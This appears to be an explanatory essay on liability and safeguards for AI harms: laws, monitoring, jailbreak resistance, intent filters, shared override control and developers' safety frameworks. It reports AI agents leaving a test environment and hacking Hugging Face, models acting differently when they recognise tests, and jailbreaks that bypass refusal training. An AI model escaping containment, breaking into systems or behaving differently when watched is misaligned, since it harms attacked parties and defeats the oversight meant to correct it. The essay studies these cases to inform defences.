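Texas took nearly the opposite approach. Its law forbids people to develop or deploy AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, a disparate impact alone does not prove intent to discriminate. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company would break this law if it built a benefits agent to cut off a minority's benefits, but probably not if it wanted only sales, even if it had read that the agent closed disputes unread before releasing it.

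The European directive replaces a 1985 law and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once she has shown that it is likely. This partly addresses Weil's concern that developers hold the evidence. In many cases, a manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, so unforeseeable behaviour may remain a defence in Europe too.

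The directive also covers less than its broad definition of a product suggests. Only individuals can claim compensation, so it would not help a company such as Hugging Face. It covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, but not financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination on their own. A woman who lost her benefits because of a faulty agent could not use the directive to recover the money. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

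The American bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two rules, both with criminal and civil penalties. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly" causes damage by hacking. A developer would be liable for failing to use reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. OpenAI was testing that ability, so a case against it as a developer would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. The rule for operators is less clear because recklessness is a state of mind, and the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, attributes it to a program. A court might have to use Ayres and Balkin's method and ask what a reasonable person would have done. The rule for developers would also let the state imprison people for something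 close to negligence, which criminal law usually punishes only when it causes death or other grave harm.

Contracts can shift liability again. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A small firm that uses an agent to answer customers could then be contractually responsible for mistakes it had little control over. These terms bind only the parties who agree to them, so a third party harmed by the agent can still sue the provider.

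All these rules depend on finding a defendant. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays for it from its own digital wallet, so that nobody can tell who started the agent. Lopez, who runs an organisation that campaigns on the legal treatment of AI, concedes that no one has documented such a case. But more ordinary attacks can also be hard to trace. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the July attack without identifying the model behind them, and learned whose agents they were when OpenAI came forward five days later.

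## Which safeguards each framing recommends

Liability may deter careless developers, but courts act only after the harm and only when there is a defendant to sue. People who build systems therefore also try to prevent harm. The right precaution depends on the cause they have in mind, as with the hospital's choice between a checksum and a code made with a secret key.

Suppose the ordering software tells the drug cabinet to release 200 milligrams. The message's checksum is the sum of the dose's digits, so the software sends 200 followed by 2. If noise on the line changes 200 to 700, the digits no longer add up to 2 and the cabinet rejects the message. But an intruder who changes the dose to 900 can also change the checksum to 9, and the cabinet accepts the message.

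If the hospital uses the keyed code instead, an intruder without the key can only guess. With a 32-bit code, each guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right.

This code also catches nearly all random errors, but unlike a checksum, it requires someone to distribute and replace keys, and a cabinet with an outdated key will reject every correct order. Neither code helps if the software calculates the wrong dose or a doctor deliberately orders a harmful one, because the message still arrives exactly as the software sent it.

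### Two lists of safeguards

Larger systems need more safeguards, but each still addresses some causes and not others.

| Framing | Safeguard | Cause it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-based | Identity checks | An outsider poses as an authorised user | The culprit has a valid login |
| | Access limits | A user opens records outside her job | Her job requires the access she abuses |
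| | Refusals by an AI model | A user asks for help with something harmful | The request looks harmless by itself |
| | Purpose limits | An operator or owner puts data to a new use | The owner changes the rule |
| | Audit logs | An insider expects to go unnoticed | Nobody reads the log, or the culprit controls it |
| Emergent-harm | Testing | The system behaves badly in conditions that engineers can reproduce | Real use differs from the test |
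| | Narrow permissions | An agent takes steps outside its task | The harm comes from steps inside the task |
| | Monitoring | The system's behaviour changes during use | Staff miss an alarm or misjudge it |
| | Staged release | A fault is too rare to appear in a small test | The harm appears only once most people use the system |
| | Shutdown | Harm is already under way | People act too late, or cannot do without the system |

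Some safeguards work against both intended misuse and unintended harm. Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do by itself and what a thief can do with the agent's password. An audit log can expose a dishonest clerk or help an engineer reconstruct a fault.

Interaction harm is the hardest kind to prevent with the safeguards on the second list. A pricing program that learns to keep prices high is still doing its assigned task, so narrow permissions don't stop it. A staged release might not reveal the problem either. In German towns with two petrol stations, margins rose only when both had adopted the software, so a trial at one station in each town would have looked harmless.

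In 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and replayed the records of the attack through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system would have alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test because the engineers already knew what had happened. The live incident of 20 September is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

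California alleges that the run nevertheless continued for two hours. If so, the delay came from deciding what to do or from carrying out the decision. In November, OpenAI described a control that stops further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. This shortens only the time needed to carry out the decision, since somebody still has to know when to give the command. Wiener had this worry about off switches.

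Monitoring also costs money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the new system's computing overhead at about 20%. A company whose rivals don't pay for such monitoring will be under pressure to cut it back.

Testing has limits that more money cannot remove. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. A model may also behave differently, and not necessarily better, if it recognises a test. In one study, models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any one of them would misbehave.

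### Ordinary users and determined attackers

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests by collecting examples of such requests and adjusting the model until it seldom answers them. Qi, Huang and colleagues explained in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) why this can work well against accidental harm but badly against an attacker.

Let *p*(*x*) be how often people send request *x*, and *L*(*x*) the harm that the model's answer does. Training on typical requests reduces the average harm,

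average harm = sum of *p*(*x*) × *L*(*x*) over all requests.

An attacker doesn't choose requests at random. He looks for one that gets a harmful answer, so the defender has to reduce

worst harm = the largest *L*(*x*) for any request.

A request that almost nobody sends contributes little to the average, so training may leave the model's answer to it unchanged. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to trigger a failure on every attempt, even if it would happen by accident only once in a million requests. If ordinary users send ten million requests, they will see that failure about ten times. An attacker who knows how to cause it can get 10,000 harmful answers from 10,000 requests.

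When Qi and colleagues wrote, attackers could easily get around the training with jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The training still reduced accidental harm, so the researchers rejected some critics' conclusion that it was worthless and recommended reporting the two results separately. Developers seldom did so. In one company's technical report on a language model, the researchers found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of which concerned attacks on the model.

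Other critics thought jailbreaks hardly mattered, because a model's instructions for building a bomb were too naive to be useful. Qi and colleagues replied that a broken safeguard is a security failure even when the answer it was meant to block is useless, as later models will give better answers. That prediction has held up well for hacking, where models can now carry out whole attacks.

Improving a model's worst-case performance can make its average performance worse. Engineers can train a model on inputs altered to fool it, which makes it harder to fool but often less accurate on ordinary inputs. If the hospital did this with a program that reads handwritten drug orders, the program would be harder for forgers to deceive but might misread more orders from honest doctors.

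A more capable model may not resist attackers better than the last one did, so developers have to test each version. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of two models it released in November 2026, its most capable yet for cybersecurity. The company had seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and adjusted which high-risk requests the models would refuse.

### Guessing intent from a request

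A model can refuse a malicious request only if it recognises it as malicious, and the request may not contain evidence of that. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful page or file. The email may say only that a project deadline is close and that the reader should click on a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so the model would have to stop writing emails altogether to be sure of never writing a phishing email.

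They found the same difficulty in other kinds of misuse. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary biology. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. This may even work better than lying. Research they cite found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones.

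When malicious requests are rare, even a very accurate filter flags mostly harmless ones. For example, a filter might catch 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, then out of a million requests the filter would catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones and also flag 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
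| Not malicious | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged requests are malicious, just under 1%. The filter misjudges a small share of requests, but there are so many honest requests that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber all the malicious ones.

The value of such a filter depends on what the company does with flagged requests. If it refuses them, it stops nearly all the malicious requests but inconveniences one honest user in a hundred. That may be worthwhile for questions about viruses but not for questions about emails. If the company reports every flagged user to the police, it will accuse about 101 innocent people for each guilty one. If a person spends three minutes reviewing each flagged request, the work will take about 505 hours.

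A second filter with the same error rates could recheck the flagged requests. If the two filters made mistakes independently, about 198 requests would remain, half of them malicious. But both filters process the same text and would probably make many of the same mistakes, much as the hospital's range check and pharmacist relied on the same wrong weight.

Looking at whole accounts helps more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reviewers can judge an account with hundreds of requests far more easily than a single request, and that they can sometimes use a past attack as evidence of intent. If each account has sent 100 requests, an honest account will receive one flag on average, while an account with 20 malicious requests will receive about 21. If the company reviews only accounts with at least ten flags, fewer than one honest account in ten million will qualify by chance.

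That last figure assumes that flags on an honest account are independent, which is often false. A toxicologist who asks about poisons all day may collect dozens of flags, though a human reviewer can find out what her job is and leave her alone. The larger drawback is that the review comes after the model has answered.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, and they can examine the link. In their view, attempts to judge intent inside the model will let harmful requests through and refuse innocent ones. Developers should still test what attackers could do with their models, but mainly to warn the people who run the other defences early. They would rather have outsiders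 lead these tests, since a developer that discovers a dangerous use it can't prevent has to admit it or keep quiet.

They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user plans to do with them, so a model should always refuse to make them. They also think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking than to misuse. When an agent misbehaves without being asked, there is no hidden user to identify, and changing the model's training may remove the cause.

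*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, accepts many of its points but rejects the general rule, because some precautions work best in the model and others in the system around it. *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies* reports a similar argument from supporters of controls on models, who say that developers can most efficiently prevent inherently harmful outputs. It finds many criticisms of such controls compelling but does not try to settle the dispute.

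Developers can also reply that a safeguard doesn't have to stop everyone. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, propose measuring how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards and using the result to estimate the remaining uplift. Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt some crime, and that 1% succeed without the model but 3% would succeed with an unprotected model. The unprotected model adds 20 successes a year. If getting past the safeguards takes so much effort that only one person in ten does it, the model adds two. A researcher who tests only whether anyone can break the safeguards would miss this reduction.

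Developers have also partly answered the objection about missing context. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes automatic filters on dangerous biological and chemical requests, with exemptions for trusted users. Checking a user's identity and workplace provides information that the text of a request does not. The company also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, though it says it can't guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting.

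OpenAI largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on political manipulation. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* treats monitoring a model after release as a better defence against influence campaigns than testing it beforehand.

Their essay is from March 2024, when people mostly used models to produce text. An agent that carries out a whole attack has much more evidence of the attack's purpose than a model that writes one email. But a user can lie about that purpose, as the spies who used Claude did when they described their attack as a defensive test. Anthropic eventually identified those accounts from their activity, which supports the view that reviewing accounts works better than judging individual requests.

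A company can monitor accounts only if it runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can use it without an account, which is one reason *AI security policy* also recommends concentrating on the effects of misuse. It describes built-in safeguards as only modestly effective even for models that a company hosts. Narayanan and Kapoor concede, however, that most of the burden of downstream defences falls on the rest of society. The developer keeps the profits, while banks, schools and newspapers have to prepare for convincing fakes.

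Understanding intent is also a safeguard against unintended harm. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI asked its models to work out what people mean and value rather than follow instructions literally. A benefits agent that did this would treat reading the disputes as part of clearing a backlog. OpenAI admitted that its current models do not fully meet the guidelines. The guidelines also need their separate instruction to minimise harm, because a model that interprets a malicious user's intent perfectly could help that user more effectively.

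### Who may override the system

A safeguard against one cause of harm can make another more dangerous. The hospital's software blocks doses outside the safe range, but doctors can override it because a few patients need such doses. The override protects those patients from the software's mistakes, but it also helps a nurse who wants opioids and has stolen a doctor's login. Removing it would stop the nurse but leave those patients untreated.

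The same conflict arises with the benefits agent. If the ministry can stop, correct or retrain the agent at will, staff can end the unread closures as soon as they hear of them, but a minister can use the same power to cut off a disloyal region. The developer could instead build an agent that refuses unlawful orders from its operator. That agent would obstruct the minister, but it would also obstruct honest staff if it mistook a proper correction for an unlawful order.

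Sharing control among several people can reduce both intended misuse and unintended harm. In an invented example, each person who holds an override has a 5% chance of being willing to misuse it and a 90% chance of responding in time when the system goes wrong, and these chances are independent.

| Who must agree | Chance that enough holders would misuse the override | Chance that the override works when needed |
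|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 90% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 99.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.01% | 72.9% |

Requiring any two of three holders protects better against both misuse and absence than trusting one person, because a dishonest holder can't act alone and two can still act if the third is asleep. Requiring all three offers the most protection against misuse, but at least one holder would be missing in more than a quarter of emergencies.

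Shared control protects against misuse only to the extent that the holders act independently, which is a strong assumption. If a chief executive appoints all three holders and can dismiss them, the chance of misuse may be close to the chance that the chief executive is dishonest. When the US Census Bureau replaced a director who had resisted requests for census returns, his successor began working to release them within days. Shared control therefore works best when the holders answer to different people.

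Different rules can also apply to stopping a system and changing what it does. The ministry might let any one of three people pause the benefits agent but require two to change its instructions. One dishonest person among them could then cause an unnecessary delay but could not redirect the agent against a region. The rule would suit the hospital less well, because a gang seeking to extort money could stop every drug order with one stolen login.

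AI companies already share some of these powers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists approval by more than one person among the protections for the weights (the numbers set by training) of unreleased models. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, but this does not give it the power to approve models.

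The two framings also conflict over how quickly to install updates. A hospital should install a security fix quickly because attackers look for known flaws, but it should test every update because faulty ones stop services. Installing the fix on two wards first is a reasonable compromise, though the other wards stay exposed for a few more days. According to Lin and colleagues, openness creates a similar conflict, since publishing how a system works helps honest people find its faults but may also show attackers where it is weak.

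### Rules that cover both

A rule written with only one framing in mind can leave a gap. Qi and colleagues note that US medical device makers already had to manage safety risks when the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they also considered cybersecurity. Legislation in 2022 required them to do so. Translation can leave the same gap, because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for safety and security. Governments that sign an agreement on "AI safety" may therefore disagree about whether it covers attackers.

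Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers both framings. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess risks from the design or functioning of their services and from how people use them. They must do so at least once a year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) gives the threshold for "very large" as 45 million monthly users in the EU, or a tenth of its population.

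The article's second paragraph, as given in Prighter's *Article 34*, also requires companies to analyse how intentional manipulation, including fake use and automated exploitation of the service, affects the risks. A platform thus starts with the possible harm and then considers who might cause it on purpose, in much the same order as STPA-Sec. The wording is broad, so its effect depends heavily on who interprets it. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* points out that Articles 34 and 35 don't mention disinformation, which appears only among the examples in the law's preamble. Experts and officials made it a central risk through years of research and discussion.

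The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, as the public summary of how it meets the code. The framework sorts severe risks into four categories:

- Cyber offence, in which the model helps people carry out large attacks on computers.
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, which includes accidents as well as attacks.
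- Harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections.
- Loss of control, in which people can't reliably direct, change or shut down the model.

The first three categories are mostly about people who misuse the model. Loss of control includes conduct by the model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI can apply this test without deciding whether the model intended anything. The framework covers only some internal use. This weakness mattered two months later, when nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model.

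The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy puts users, insiders and AI systems in one table. At the highest threshold, where AI could replace or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, it recommends that developers show that none of the three could cause a catastrophe. The precautions overlap heavily, since dividing up access and monitoring internal work would restrain either a dishonest engineer or a misaligned model. The company also plans to search its development records for worrying behaviour by both. The recommended limits on insiders also apply to the chief executive, so they address the danger from owners, which other schemes leave out.

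Anthropic presents that recommendation as something the whole industry should do, separate from its own plans, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone because less careful rivals would then set the pace. A safeguard against misuse by the chief executive is weakest if the chief executive's own company can decide whether to adopt it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent assessment of the change, considers it better to be honest about the limits on what a company can do alone than to keep commitments it won't follow, but adds that the effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies respond.

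OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), starts from what a model can do, so one finding can call for safeguards against both misuse and unintended harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached the framework's critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A criminal could use that ability, and an AI agent could use it without being asked, so the company described safeguards against abuse alongside alignment and monitoring.

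OpenAI had already begun to give unintended behaviour more attention. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited the Hugging Face attack as one reason to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any trial-and-error training of the most advanced models. The company described a full safety case, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

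By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* assigned safeguards to stages of a model's life. During research, the company contains the model. When employees start to use it, the company tests its alignment and watches its behaviour closely. At release, the company adds protection against misuse by the public and further protection against misalignment. This order makes sense because a model can misbehave before it has customers. But employees can also misuse a model before release, so controls on insiders have to start during research.

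None of these rules would do much to protect people who lose their benefits because an agent closed their disputes unread. Article 34 applies to online platforms and search engines. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophes such as threats to human existence. OpenAI's framework gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as examples of severe harm. Thousands of wrongly closed disputes, spread over many offices and months, might never count as one incident.
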